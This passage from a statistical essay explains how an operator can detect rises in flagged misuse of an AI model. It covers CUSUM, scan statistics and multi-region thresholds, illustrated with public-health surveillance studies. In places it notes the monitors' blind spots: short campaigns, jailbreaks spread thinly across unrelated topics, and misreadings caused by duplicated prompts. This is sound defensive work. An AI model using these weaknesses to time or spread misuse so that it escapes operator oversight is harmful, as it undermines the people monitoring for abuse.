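| One of the affected cells | 1 → 3 | 1.30 | 5.3 days |

If the operator knows the five affected cells in advance, monitoring them provides 26 times as much evidence per day as monitoring the total. Monitoring only some of them also loses evidence, since each contributes a fifth of the 6.48 nats. Choosing the wrong region can therefore harm detection more than choosing a somewhat wrong threshold.

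The formula is approximate because it leaves out how far W overshoots the threshold and how often W returns to zero early on. It becomes more accurate as b grows. It is close for the total, where a more careful calculation gives about 27 days. For the five cells, the true average is 1.75 days, because the operator checks only at the end of each day and the first day's count is enough to cross the threshold only 43% of the time.

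A longer ARL adds relatively little delay because the threshold b grows with the logarithm of the ARL. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds 2.3 nats to b, which delays detection by about a third of a day for the five cells and about nine days for the total. The bound is conservative, so using it to set b lengthens the delay. With b = 6.9, the total also has an actual ARL of about 9,000 days. An operator who used simulation to find the threshold for a true ARL of 1,000 days would get about 4.7, and the delay would fall from 27 days to 18.

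CUSUM's advantage over judging each day separately depends on the size of the change. In the five cells, the single-day rule with a threshold of 15 flags takes 1.9 days to detect the change. CUSUM with b = 6.9 is only slightly faster, though its ARL is twice as long. The difference is larger when the operator wants fewer false alarms. With b = 14.9, CUSUM guarantees the ARL of the 20-flag rule, nearly 8,000 years, and detects the change in about 3 days instead of 8. For the total, a single-day rule with an ARL of 9,000 days would need a count of 255, which happens about once in two years at 210 flags a day, while CUSUM takes 27 days to detect the change.

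### Lorden's worst case and Moustakides' theorem

Whether another rule can beat CUSUM depends on how we measure delay, because the delay varies with the day of the change. A rule can react faster to a change on day 50 by being more sensitive around day 50 and less sensitive at other times. Bartroff and Tartakovsky note that among rules with the same ARL, none has the shortest expected delay for every possible change point.

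Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, made the comparison possible by judging each rule on its worst case. Let ν be the last normal day. Lorden's measure is

D(T) = sup over ν of ess sup E_ν[(T − ν)⁺ | X₁, …, X_ν].

E_ν is the expected value when the change comes right after day ν, and (T − ν)⁺ is the delay, or zero if the alarm came earlier. "Ess sup" means the largest value over all histories up to day ν, ignoring those with probability zero. D(T) is therefore the expected delay for the worst change point after the worst run of earlier counts. The aim is to find the rule with the smallest D(T) among all rules whose ARL is at least a chosen value γ.

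The worst history for CUSUM is one that leaves W at zero when the change begins, because W can never be lower. Veeravalli and Banerjee use this to show that the worst-case delay equals the delay for a change at the start of monitoring, so the worst-case delay is easy to simulate. In the five cells the worst case is also the usual one, because W is zero on about 96% of normal days.

Lorden proved that CUSUM with b = ln γ is asymptotically optimal. Its worst-case delay is approximately ln γ / I, no rule with the same ARL can do better than ln γ / I to the same approximation, and the ratio between the two approaches 1 as γ grows. This still allowed another rule to be somewhat faster at any particular ARL. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, closed that gap by proving that Page's rule is exactly optimal. For every γ ≥ 1, if the operator sets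 the threshold so that the ARL equals γ, no rule with an ARL of γ or more has a smaller worst-case delay. (The exact theorem follows Lorden's original convention, in which an alarm on the first day after the change counts as a delay of one day.)

The theorem concerns the actual ARL, which can be far above the bound e^b. With b = 6.9 on the five cells, CUSUM is the best rule among those with an ARL of about 9,000 days or more. Rules that give a false alarm every 1,000 days can detect a change faster, including CUSUM with a lower threshold.

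In 1985 the statistician Moshe Pollak proposed a less pessimistic measure than Lorden's. It still takes the worst change point but averages over the histories that have not yet led to an alarm. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) shows that the delay under Pollak's measure never exceeds the delay under Lorden's. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe both measures as games against an adversary who chooses when the change happens. The adversary sees the data in Lorden's version but knows only how well the detector performs in Pollak's. People who misuse a model can choose when to start but can't normally see the operator's counts, so Pollak's version seems closer to their situation.

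CUSUM is also asymptotically optimal under Pollak's measure, but here the Shiryaev–Roberts rule is a strong alternative. It bases its alarm on R instead of W, and its delay is within a constant of the best possible. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) proves that this rule exactly minimises the sum of expected delays over all possible change points. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that, in one comparison, CUSUM was faster for changes that came early and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule was faster for changes that came late. Either would serve an operator well, and the choice between them matters much less than the choice of region.

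### What the guarantees assume

Exact optimality requires that the operator know the distribution of counts before and after the change. The observations must also be independent, with one fixed distribution on each side of the change, and there must be a single abrupt change that lasts. Live traffic can violate all of these conditions.

The classical theory requires the distributions before and after the change to be known. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models*, observe that its optimal algorithms all compute likelihood ratios from those two densities. However, the proof of the ARL bound on false alarms never uses the true raised rate, so a wrong guess at that rate lengthens the detection delay but leaves the bound intact. A wrong normal rate invalidates the bound, because the expected value of L is then no longer 1.

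The distribution assumed for normal daily counts must have the right shape as well as the right average. Suppose again that every flag in the five cells comes with one duplicate. The average is still 5 flags a day, but high counts are much more common than the Poisson distribution predicts. With the same threshold of 6.9, the ARL falls from about 9,000 days to about 190, far below the formula's minimum of 1,000.

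Dependence does less harm if the operator models it. In 1998, T. L. Lai extended the theory to observations that depend on earlier ones. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of his work, CUSUM remains asymptotically optimal under certain regularity conditions if each likelihood ratio uses the probability of today's data given all the earlier data. The ARL bound also holds, since step 1 of the proof needs only that the expected value of L is 1 given the past. For the same reason, it holds when traffic changes, as long as the baseline follows the exposure. However, it is hard to model correctly how flags depend on one another.

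The last assumption excludes short campaigns. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that the classical criteria may be unsuitable if a change is temporary and an alarm after it ends is of little use. If the tripling in the five cells lasts one day, CUSUM starting from zero has a 43% chance of catching it that day. If it lasts a week and the operator watches only the total, W gains about 1.7 nats on average, a quarter of the alarm threshold. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse that grows gradually, although W will still climb once the rate is high enough to make the average increment positive.

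### One conversation at a time

Nothing forces the operator to wait for the end of the day. A conversation is either flagged or not, which makes it a Bernoulli trial (a single yes-or-no observation), and CUSUM can update after each one. If the flag rate rises from p₀ to p₁, the increment is

Z = ln(p₁/p₀) for a flagged conversation, and
Z = ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] for an unflagged one.

When the rate in the five cells rises from 0.2% to 0.6%, each flag adds 1.1 nats and each unflagged conversation subtracts 0.004, so it takes about 274 unflagged conversations to cancel one flag. After the change, each conversation adds only 0.0026 nats on average, but 2,500 conversations add 6.5 nats, practically the same as the daily count does.

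The threshold for daily totals can't be reused here, because the bound e^b is measured in steps, and a step is now one conversation. With b = 6.9, the bound guarantees an ARL of only 1,000 conversations, which the five cells receive in under ten hours. The actual ARL is much longer, about 310 days, but still short of the target. A threshold of about 8.1 gives an actual ARL of 1,000 days and detects the tripling after about 1.2 days on average. Daily totals with a similar ARL take about 1.4 days, so checking each conversation detects the tripling a few hours sooner.

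The saving is small here, but the Bernoulli version has another advantage when flags are rare. Ordinary control charts work badly when most counts are zero, and a partition into 2,000 cells would leave most cells empty on most days. *SPC Charts for Rare Events* explains that the lower control limit stays at zero and that tests based on runs above or below the median fail once more than half of the points are zero. The chapter suggests charting the number of opportunities or the time between events instead, or using a Bernoulli CUSUM.

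Another version, the geometric CUSUM, updates once per flag, using the number of conversations since the previous flag. *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart* treats it as equivalent to the Bernoulli version and tabulates settings for normal rates from 4% down to 0.1%, with rules for extending them to 0.01%. These tables cover the running example's normal rate of 0.2%.

The Bernoulli CUSUM has done well in comparisons on rare events. *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates* (Sego, Woodall and Reynolds, 2008) compares it, for monitoring rare health events such as congenital malformations, with the Sets method, which looks for several unusually short gaps between events in a row, and with two modifications of that method. The paper measures the average delay in detecting a change that begins after each chart has been running for some time, whereas nearly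 all earlier comparisons involving the Sets method started the change and the chart together. The Bernoulli CUSUM was faster in all but a very few of the many cases tested.

The CUSUM does not rank first in every comparison. *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* compared four charts for spotting doctors whose performance was out of line. The average run length was 23.0 periods for an ordinary chart of proportions, 7.2 for a CUSUM on grouped data, 6.7 for the Bernoulli CUSUM and 5.5 for an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent observations more weight. A shorter run length is an advantage only if the charts have equal false-alarm rates, so the small gap between the last two is weak evidence about which is better. The ordinary chart's run length was more than three times that of the Bernoulli CUSUM, which is consistent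 with the running example, where judging each period separately is the slowest way to detect a modest but persistent change.

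## The spatial scan statistic: finding where a rate is raised

CUSUM detects the tripling in under two days if it monitors the right five cells, but the operator does not know which five those are. The spatial scan statistic searches for them by scoring many overlapping regions on the same batch of data and keeping the highest score. It then estimates how often the same search would find a score that high by chance.

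Searching helps because nobody knows beforehand how large the affected region will be. Neill (2009), in *Expectation-based scan statistics for monitoring spatial time series data*, calls this difficulty "the curse of fixed partitions", because no single size of unit suits every outbreak. Neill added simulated outbreaks to a year of emergency-department records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and allowed each method one false alarm a month. Monitoring each square of a map grid separately detected outbreaks in an average of 2.62 days with the best grid, which had nine squares, and 3.29 days with the finest, which had 1,024. Scanning all the rectangles on the finest grid took 2.22 days. The scan was slower only when an outbreak covered the whole county, taking 2.17 days compared with 1.84 for monitoring the county total.

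### Kulldorff's method on one day of flags

Kulldorff and Nagarwalla introduced a likelihood-ratio test for disease clusters of any size in *Spatial disease clusters* (1995) and applied it to leukaemia cases in upstate New York. Kulldorff set out the general theory in *A spatial scan statistic* (1997). Health departments mostly run the test in the SaTScan program.

The method takes one batch of data, here a single day's flags, and has four steps.

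1. List the candidate regions without looking at the day's flags. The tree of topics described earlier has 200 cells, 40 middle categories of five cells each and 8 top categories of 25, which makes 248 regions. Suppose that the five affected cells form one middle category.

2. Compute a likelihood ratio for each region. Let C be the day's total number of flags, c the number in the region, and μ the number expected there if the C flags followed the baselines. The day has 210 flags, and the region normally produces 5 of every 200, so μ = 210 × 5/200 = 5.25, while c = 15. If nothing has changed, each flag falls in the region with probability μ/C. If the region's rate is raised, the probability is higher, and the value that fits best is the observed share, c/C. Dividing the two binomial likelihoods gives

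λ = (c/μ)^c × [(C − c)/(C − μ)]^(C − c) if c > μ, and λ = 1 otherwise.

For the five cells, ln λ = 15 ln(15/5.25) + 195 ln(195/204.75) = 6.23 nats, so the day's flags are about 500 times as likely with the best-fitting raised rate as with no change.

3. Keep the largest ratio. This is the scan statistic, and the region that attains it is the most likely region.

4. Simulate the search. Scatter 210 flags at random over the 200 cells in proportion to their baselines, score all 248 regions again, and record the highest score. After 999 such simulated days,

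p = (1 + number of simulated days that score at least as high as the real one) / 1,000.

If 6.23 is the day's highest score, p is about 0.03. If the operator had chosen the five cells in advance, the probability of 15 or more of the 210 flags falling there by chance would have been about 1 in 3,300. Searching 248 regions therefore makes such a coincidence about a hundred times more likely. An operator who scanned every day and raised an alarm whenever p was 0.03 or lower would get about one false alarm a month. A p-value of 0.001, the lowest that 999 simulations can give, would require about 18 flags in the five cells.

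The simulation repeats the whole search, so it accounts for the overlap between regions: every middle category shares its flags with five cells and one top category. Multiplying each region's own p-value by 248 would be a cruder way to allow for the search because it ignores this overlap.

The formula above is the Poisson version. The Bernoulli version treats each conversation as a separate yes-or-no observation. Abolhassani and Prates (2021), in *An up-to-date review of scan statistics*, describe its hypotheses: an individual has probability p of being a case inside the region and a lower probability q outside, against a single probability everywhere. With n conversations in the region and N in total, the log-likelihood ratio is

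ln λ = c ln(c/n) + (n − c) ln(1 − c/n)
+ (C − c) ln[(C − c)/(N − n)] + (N − n − C + c) ln[1 − (C − c)/(N − n)]
− C ln(C/N) − (N − C) ln(1 − C/N),

again only if the rate is higher inside than outside. For 15 flags in 2,500 conversations, out of 210 in 100,000, it gives 6.25 instead of 6.23. The two versions differ noticeably only where flags are common.

If the operator calculates expected counts from exposure alone, both versions test whether a region's rate is higher than the rate elsewhere, but the operator wants to know whether it is higher than it used to be. Every day, such a scan would report topics that always have many flags, such as unconstrained role-play. The Poisson formula accepts any expected counts, so the operator can calculate them from each cell's own history instead. The Bernoulli version has no way to include a separate normal rate for each cell.

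Kulldorff proved that his test is "individually most powerful" for testing a uniform rate everywhere against a single raised rate in one region. *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection* (Neill, 2009) explains that this property mainly concerns identifying the right region, rather than deciding whether any region is affected. The property is also weaker than being "uniformly most powerful", and it assumes independent Poisson counts, an assumption that real data seldom meet.

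### When the rate rises everywhere

Kulldorff's statistic compares the rate inside a region with the rate outside it, so it cannot detect a rise that affects all regions equally. If flags tripled in all 200 cells, the day's total would be 600. The five cells would have 15 flags, which is also the expected number (600 × 5/200), so they would score zero, as would every other region.

The expectation-based Poisson scan, which Neill and colleagues proposed in 2005, compares each region only with its own past. If B is the region's baseline, then

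ln λ = c ln(c/B) + B − c if c > B, and 0 otherwise.

For the five cells, the score is 15 ln 3 + 5 − 15, or 6.48. The formula is the CUSUM increment for one day, with the assumed multiplier r replaced by c/B, the multiplier that best fits that day's data. If the count in every cell tripled and the operator had included all traffic as a candidate region, that region would score 259.

The same sensitivity can cause false alarms when the baselines are wrong. Suppose a new classifier flags 30% more conversations in every cell. All traffic together then has 260 flags against a baseline of 200 and scores 8.2, which is higher than the score for the real tripling in five cells. Kulldorff's statistic would not change, because an error that multiplies all the expected counts by the same factor cancels out. An operator could run both and treat a high expectation-based score with a low Kulldorff score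 as a sign of a general change, in the classifier or in the users. Each test would then need a higher threshold to keep the combined number of false alarms the same.

### Neill's comparison on hospital and pharmacy data

Neill's *An empirical comparison* tested the two statistics on four sets of daily counts by ZIP code from Allegheny County: emergency visits with respiratory complaints, and sales of thermometers, cough and cold remedies, and fever remedies. He injected 12,000 simulated outbreaks, 1,000 of each size in each dataset. Small outbreaks affected 1 to 10 ZIP codes, medium ones 10 to 20, and large ones the whole county. Each lasted a week and added more cases every day.

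He tried Kulldorff's statistic, the expectation-based Poisson statistic and a Gaussian version that estimates the variance separately. Each used four ways of forecasting the expected counts, all based on the average of the previous 28 days, with or without corrections for the season and the day of the week. Every method searched the same rectangles and had a threshold that allowed one false alarm a month. An undetected outbreak counted as seven days' delay. These are the results with both corrections:

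| Dataset | Average count a day | Small outbreaks, days to detect: Kulldorff | Small outbreaks, days to detect: expectation-based | Large outbreaks detected: Kulldorff | Large outbreaks detected: expectation-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 34 | 3.61 | 3.32 | 40% | 100% |
| Thermometers | 41 | 4.06 | 3.81 | 12% | 93% |
| Cough and cold remedies | 2,428 | 2.06 | 2.57 | 61% | 99% |
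| Fever remedies | 1,322 | 2.61 | 3.89 | 24% | 84% |

Kulldorff's statistic missed most of the large outbreaks in three of the four datasets, as expected from the algebra. When counts were high, it detected small outbreaks faster than the expectation-based statistic. Neill had suspected that poor forecasts of county-wide trends would affect it less, and the cough and cold data support this. Adding only the seasonal correction cut the expectation-based statistic's delay for small outbreaks from 4.13 days to 2.83, while Kulldorff's took 2.33 days with or without it. The Gaussian version, which should have suited counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, was consistently slower than the expectation-based Poisson version.

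A further experiment measured how many extra cases each method needed to detect outbreaks as they spread to more ZIP codes. On emergency visits, which averaged about 0.4 per ZIP code, Kulldorff's statistic performed much worse once more than a third of the ZIP codes were affected. On cough and cold sales, which averaged about 42 per ZIP code, it needed fewer cases than the expectation-based version until about two-thirds were affected. The running example has one flag per cell per day, so it is closer to the emergency visit data. This favours the expectation-based version, although the two scores hardly differ for a region as small as five cells in 200.

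The comparison also tested the simulated p-values. On days without an injected outbreak, a p-value below 0.05 should occur about 5% of the time. The two Poisson statistics produced one on 5–7% of such days in the emergency data, but on 11–57% in the sales data. Kulldorff's simulation assumes that cases occur independently, an assumption the sales data evidently violate.

Repeated prompts cause the same problem with flags. If every flag in the example came with one duplicate, a score of 6.23 would appear somewhere in the topic tree on roughly two normal days in five, but a simulation that scattered the flags one by one would still give a p-value of 0.03. Running more simulations doesn't help, because it only estimates the wrong distribution more precisely. Neill increased the number of simulations from 100 to 1,000, and the expectation-based statistic with the plain 28-day average still took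 6.17 days to detect medium outbreaks in the cough and cold data. With a threshold taken from past scores, it took 4.16 days.

He therefore recommends the second approach wherever enough history exists. To allow one false alarm a month, the operator calculates the highest regional score for each past day and sets the threshold at the level that only one day in thirty exceeded. For the expectation-based statistic, this threshold was between 6.0 and 6.7 in the emergency data, depending on the forecast, and as high as 68.6 in the cough and cold data. A threshold from one source of data may therefore be useless for another.

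Neill advises using at least a year of history. Few operators will have a year of comparable flags, since classifiers change; Anthropic alone changed two between June and August 2026. An operator that has kept enough conversations could fill in the missing history by running the current classifier over them.

### Which regions to search

The list of candidate regions affects both the cost of the search and the kinds of rise it can find. In the example, with neighbourhoods of up to 20 cells, the main options compare as follows:

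| Candidate regions | Scores to compute | What the search tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Branches of the topic tree | 248 | Rises divided between branches |
| Each cell with its nearest neighbours | Up to 4,000 | Elongated or patchy groups |
| All connected shapes within each neighbourhood | Up to about 100 million | Some weak, compact rises |
| All subsets of each neighbourhood, with the fast method | About 4,000 | Groups spread beyond one neighbourhood |
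| All subsets of the 200 cells, with the fast method | 200 | Small rises, because chance sets score higher |

Nearest-neighbour regions take little computation to search but, like circles on a map, fit long, narrow outbreaks badly. Tango and Takahashi's *A flexibly shaped spatial scan statistic for detecting clusters* includes an example with four areas where the true risk was three times normal. The circular scan flagged two of them. The flexible scan, which searches every connected shape within a neighbourhood, flagged all four and one unaffected area.

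Searching more shapes also creates more chances for a coincidence, which raises the threshold. Takahashi, Kulldorff and colleagues (2008), in *A flexibly shaped space-time scan statistic for disease outbreak detection and monitoring*, compared circles with flexible shapes on simulated outbreaks in New York City's 176 ZIP codes. When a strong outbreak affected a single ZIP code, circles detected it on the first day in 86% of simulations and flexible shapes in 76%. For a strong outbreak in 20 ZIP codes along the Hudson River, flexible shapes detected it on the first day in 66% and circles in 60%. Circles allowed to cover up to half the population reached 63%, and they matched flexible shapes, at about 30%, for a weaker outbreak in the same place. The gain was modest even for a shape that circles fit poorly. With clusters of prompts, unlike ZIP codes, the operator must first decide which ones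 count as adjacent.

Flexible searches also need much more computation as neighbourhoods grow, because the number of subsets doubles with every cell added. Tango and Takahashi's method is impractical beyond about 30 cells. Abolhassani and Prates describe a faster method that joins neighbouring cells into a single branching network, using the links between the most similar rates, and considers only the pieces formed by cutting one link. With 200 cells, this leaves about 200 candidates. The regions it reports are often too large, a fault known as the "octopus effect".

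*Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection* (Neill, 2012) shows how to find the highest-scoring subset of cells without scoring every subset. The operator ranks the cells by flags divided by baseline, then scores the top cell, the top two, the top three and so on. One of these sets always has the highest score of all subsets, for both Kulldorff's statistic and the expectation-based one.

To prove this, suppose the best set contains cell a but leaves out cell b, although b's ratio of flags to baseline is at least as high. We can change the set by dropping a or by adding b. We average the flags and baselines of the two changed sets, weighted so that the average baseline equals the original's. This average has at least as many flags as the original, so it scores at least as high. Because the score is a convex function, the average cannot score higher than both changed sets. At least one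 of the changes therefore does not lower the score, and repeating the argument leads to a set made up of the top-ranked cells.

Neill estimated that checking all subsets of 97 ZIP codes one by one would take more than 10²⁰ years for a single day of data, whereas the ranking takes about 0.04 seconds. Yet the unrestricted search detects outbreaks poorly. On an ordinary day in the example, about 53 of the 200 cells have two or more flags by chance, for a total of about 126 flags. Pooling those cells after seeing the counts would give an expectation-based score of more than 35, compared with 6.48 for the five cells where misuse has really risen.

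Neill solves this by applying the ranking within each neighbourhood separately. He tested the method on 2,000 simulated outbreaks of ten different shapes, allowing one false alarm a month. Searching circles took an average of 9.43 days to detect an outbreak and detected 79% of them. Searching all subsets took 10.25 days and detected 71%. Searching subsets within ten-cell neighbourhoods took 7.60 days and, with well-chosen settings, detected more than 90%. Local subsets are therefore the strongest option in the table for data with a meaningful measure of distance, although distances between embeddings are less reliable than distances on a map.

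Scanning the branches of a topic tree requires no distances, but a rise can be split between branches. Suppose three of the five cells belong to one middle category and two to another. The best-scoring branch is then the category with three, which has 11 flags and a Kulldorff score of about 2.5 instead of 6.23. On most normal days, some branch of the tree scores higher than that.

A small tree may not need a scan. *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (Allévius and Höhle, 2018) describes a study of fox rabies in the German state of Hesse that ran a separate detector for each of 26 districts, for three larger administrative units and for the whole state. These detectors were enough to identify the districts of an outbreak in March 2000.

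How the operator divides the traffic into cells affects where false alarms occur, whichever list the operator chooses. Abolhassani and Prates warn that scan statistics tend to find clusters where the cells are small and numerous, because more candidate regions overlap there. If the operator divides coding into 80 fine topics and medicine into five broad ones, coding will produce more than its share of false alarms.

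### Scanning a family tree in New York City

New York City's health department has applied the method to categories instead of places. *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* (Greene, Latash and colleagues, 2025) describes weekly searches for new coronavirus variants from August 2021 to November 2023 and, in the last year of that period, for clusters of salmonella infections. In both cases the categories formed a genetic family tree, and a candidate region was a variant or strain together with all its descendants. The department used TreeScan, free software that researchers also use to look for unexpected side effects of drugs and vaccines.

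TreeScan compared each branch's recent share of cases with its earlier share. If a branch had 5.4% of the earlier cases and the recent period had 100 cases, the branch's expected number of recent cases was 5.4. The search covered recent periods of 14 to 28 days for the coronavirus and 1 to 90 days for salmonella. To simulate data without any new cluster, the software shuffled the dates among the cases and left each case on its branch. Like Kulldorff's original statistic, this design cannot detect a rise in all branches at once, but the department was looking for variants whose share of cases was growing.

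It graded alarms by their recurrence interval, the time between analyses divided by the p-value. On 22 June 2023 a search of 200 branches took just over four minutes and produced six alarms. One was for the variant EG.5.1, with 11 cases against 2.5 expected and a recurrence interval of 35 years. The World Health Organization began monitoring its parent, EG.5, four weeks later and declared it a variant of interest three weeks after that. Greene and colleagues present this as an illustration and do not give a full count of correct and false alarms for the coronavirus. Another of the six alarms, for a variant with only five cases, had a longer recurrence interval of 55 years.

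The salmonella results are easier to assess because the department followed up every cluster. TreeScan found 17 clusters in one year. Two were data errors in which the laboratory had sequenced more than one sample from the same patient. The other 15 were plausible outbreaks, but investigators found no common source for seven.

The city's laboratory was also looking for clusters by its usual rules, which count a few closely related samples within 60 days as a cluster. Twelve of the 13 plausible clusters that did not involve typhoid-type infections were genetically close enough to fit those rules, and the laboratory found nine of them at about the same time. It could not have found two others, because other laboratories had tested all the samples, and it missed one because of a technical fault. TreeScan therefore mostly confirmed what specialists were already finding, and it helped mainly by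 covering gaps in their data and procedures.

Several of the salmonella clusters had only two cases, and one of these had a recurrence interval of 33 years because both patients had the same rare strain. Two flags in a cell that almost never produces any would similarly score highly, even though they might come from one person sending the same prompt twice.

The tree caused the clearest failure. In October 2022, several branches of the BQ family of coronavirus variants set off alarms for the first time, two of them with the longest recurrence interval the software could report. The variants had already been circulating for more than a month, but an update to the naming system had just moved existing cases into those branches. A frozen partition of prompts carries the same risk.

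TreeScan also does not account for the genetic distance between branches. Greene and colleagues warn that it could miss outbreaks linked to reptiles or backyard poultry, which often involve several unrelated strains.

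## Running the search for a region continuously

CUSUM accumulates evidence from day to day, but the operator has to choose which region it monitors. The spatial scan finds the region, but the one-day version described so far doesn't use evidence accumulated on earlier days. There are three main ways to search for the region while accumulating evidence over time.

The approach that needs the least computation is to run one CUSUM on the total number of flags and scan for a region only after it raises an alarm. This keeps false alarms from the CUSUM separate from false findings by the scan. If flags arrive independently and no region has changed relative to the others, a high total does not affect how the flags divide among the cells. Kulldorff's p-value is conditional on the total, so it is as valid on the day of an alarm as on any other day. The drawback is that the scan has to wait for the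 alarm.

A second way is to scan each day's flags separately and raise an alarm when the p-value is low enough. With the 248 branches of the topic tree, a p-value of 0.001 requires about 18 flags in the five cells. After the tripling, those cells average 15 flags a day, so they reach 18 on one day in four.

The third is to run a separate CUSUM for every region and raise an alarm when the largest value reaches the threshold b. The detector reports the region with that value. For 248 regions and an ARL of at least 1,000 days, b is 12.4, for reasons given below.

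These are the average delays when each CUSUM uses the size of rise that actually occurs:

| Design | Flags in the five cells triple (5 → 15) | Flags in the five cells double (5 → 10) |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on the total, then a scan | 27 days | about 100 days |
| Fresh scan of each day's flags | 4 days | about 70 days |
| One CUSUM per region | 2.6 days | about 7 days |

For the tripling, a fresh daily scan is nearly as good as the region CUSUMs. For the doubling, it is ten times slower, because hardly any single day is high enough to raise an alarm and each scan ignores high counts from earlier days. Health departments usually avoid this by scanning several days at once.

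### Windows that reach back from today

Kulldorff adapted his scan to repeated monitoring in 2001. As Allévius and Höhle describe it, the scan searches space-time cylinders, each with a region as its base and a number of days as its height. Every cylinder must end today, since an outbreak that is already over needs no alarm. With 248 regions and durations of 1 to 14 days, the operator would score 3,472 cylinders each evening and keep the highest-scoring one.

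This is very close to running a CUSUM for each region. In the earlier six-day illustration, the five cells had 27 flags over the last two days (13 and 14) against a baseline of 10. CUSUM gave 9.7 nats. The expectation-based scan score for the same two-day cylinder is 27 ln 2.7 + 10 − 27, or 9.8 nats. The scores differ slightly because CUSUM uses a fixed rate multiplier of 3, while the scan uses the best-fitting multiplier, here 2.7.

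CUSUM's W is the largest log-likelihood ratio over all possible starting days. The largest W over all regions is therefore the largest ratio over all regions and starting days, which is a space-time scan with a fixed multiplier and no limit on how far back a cylinder reaches. Sonesson (2007) showed in *A CUSUM framework for detection of space–time disease clusters using scan statistics* that the space-time scans proposed up to then all fit into a general CUSUM framework. He traced the crucial differences between them to assumptions about the spatial process, such as which regions a cluster may occupy and how large a rise the method should detect. He also applied the methods to tularaemia, a bacterial infection, in Sweden.

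A scan that runs every day is a sequential detector, so an operator can judge it by its ARL and its delay. The two traditions still differ in the alarm limit. CUSUM compares its statistic with a fixed threshold, while Kulldorff's method computes a new p-value at each analysis.

*Evaluation of Scan Methods Used in the Monitoring of Public Health Surveillance* (2007), a Virginia Tech dissertation, simulated a single series of independent Poisson counts and found that a Poisson CUSUM typically detected a rise sooner than the scan did. Because the simulation had no regions, it compares how the two methods accumulate evidence over time but doesn't test how well they search for the affected region.

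### The price of searching

Running many CUSUMs at once requires a higher b, and the earlier proof for a single region can be extended to show how much higher.

Suppose the casino from that proof has a separate table for each of the M regions, and one new gambler joins each table every day. Let R_j be the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic for region j, which is the total money held by the gamblers at that table, and let S be the sum of R_j over all M regions.

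1. If nothing has changed, the money at each table grows on average by the newcomer's one dollar. The sum S therefore grows on average by M dollars a day, and S_t − Mt is a martingale.

2. Let T be the day of the first alarm in any region, and stop on day T or day n, whichever comes first. The expected value of S at that moment is M times the expected number of days elapsed.

3. At the alarm, at least one region has W ≥ b, so one gambler at its table has at least e^b dollars. S is at least as large.

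4. Hence M × (expected days elapsed) ≥ e^b × P(T ≤ n). Letting n grow gives

ARL ≥ e^b / M.

The argument doesn't require the regions to be independent. They can overlap, share flags or rise and fall together, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whatever the dependence. But every bet must be fair given yesterday's data from all the cells, including those outside the region. For example, if a jailbreak that appears in role-play on Monday reliably reaches translation on Tuesday, the baseline for translation has to account for that.

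To guarantee a given ARL, the operator sets b = ln(ARL) + ln M. The search thus adds ln M nats to the threshold and about ln M / I days to the delay, where I is the evidence gained per day. For an ARL of 1,000 days and a tripling in the five cells, at 6.48 nats a day, the cost is as follows:

| Regions searched | M | b | b / I |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five cells, known in advance | 1 | 6.9 | 1.1 days |
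| Branches of the topic tree | 248 | 12.4 | 1.9 days |
| A list of 2,000 regions | 2,000 | 14.5 | 2.2 days |
| All sets of five cells | 2.5 billion | 28.6 | 4.4 days |
| All sets of any size | 2²⁰⁰ | 145.5 | 22 days |

With 2,000 regions, not knowing which one to watch delays detection by about one day. This is still true if the operator checks only at the end of each day, when the average delay is 1.75 days for a known region and 2.9 days for an unknown one. The added delay grows with the logarithm of the number of regions searched, so it stays small even for very long lists, but not for a search over every possible subset.

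The added delay from searching many regions is small here partly because a tripling is such a large change. If flags in the five cells rose by only half, from 5 a day to 7.5, each day would add 0.54 nats. Searching 2,000 regions would then lengthen the delay from about 13 days to 27. An operator who expects modest rises therefore has much more reason to keep the list of regions short.

The bound is also conservative. If it is as loose as it was for a single region, simulating the whole detector could lower b by about 2.2 nats and shorten the delay in detecting the tripling by a third of a day. Overlap between regions probably makes the bound even looser.

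An operator can instead raise the alarm when the sum S reaches M × ARL. The guarantee is the same, and with the same M and ARL this alarm never comes later than the one based on the largest CUSUM, because if one region's CUSUM is large enough to trigger that alarm, the sum has also reached its limit.

In her Brazilian doctoral thesis, *Sistemas Prospectivos para Vigilância Espaço-tempo*, Correa (2011) tested a spatial Shiryaev–Roberts detector of this general kind on simulated events in a square. She set its threshold for an ARL of 650 events. Over 100 runs without a cluster, the average time to a false alarm was 998 events when the detector assumed a 50% rise and about 1,150 when it assumed a tripling, so here too the threshold was conservative, with false alarms rarer than intended. She also tried three simpler detectors, with thresholds from a formula for random walks. Their average times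 to a false alarm were 508, 315 and 408 events, all short of the target. The formula was exact for a walk that moves up or down by one with equal probability. The first detector, the only one that moved in steps of one, came closest to the target.

### When a rise is spread over many cells

Taking the largest CUSUM works well if the rise is concentrated in a region on the list, but badly if the rise is small and spread across many cells. Suppose flags go up by 10% in all 200 cells. The five-cell CUSUM, set to detect a tripling, loses about 4 nats on an average day and stays near zero. A CUSUM on the total, set to detect a 10% rise, raises an alarm after about eight days.

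Between these extremes is a rise in scattered cells that no region contains, as when people carry one jailbreak across unrelated topics. Here are approximate average delays if flags triple in a number of unrelated cells, with both detectors set to guarantee an ARL of 1,000 days:

| Cells affected, out of 200 | Largest of 200 single-cell CUSUMs | CUSUM on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | about 600 days |
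| 5 | 6 days | 27 days |
| 10 | 5 days | 8 days |
| 20 | 4.4 days | 2.6 days |

The total detects the rise faster than the maximum once about 13 cells are affected. The maximum improves only slowly as more cells are affected, because it depends on a single cell and additional affected cells only raise the chance that one of them will climb early. The total combines the extra flags from all affected cells, but also includes the noise from every unaffected cell.

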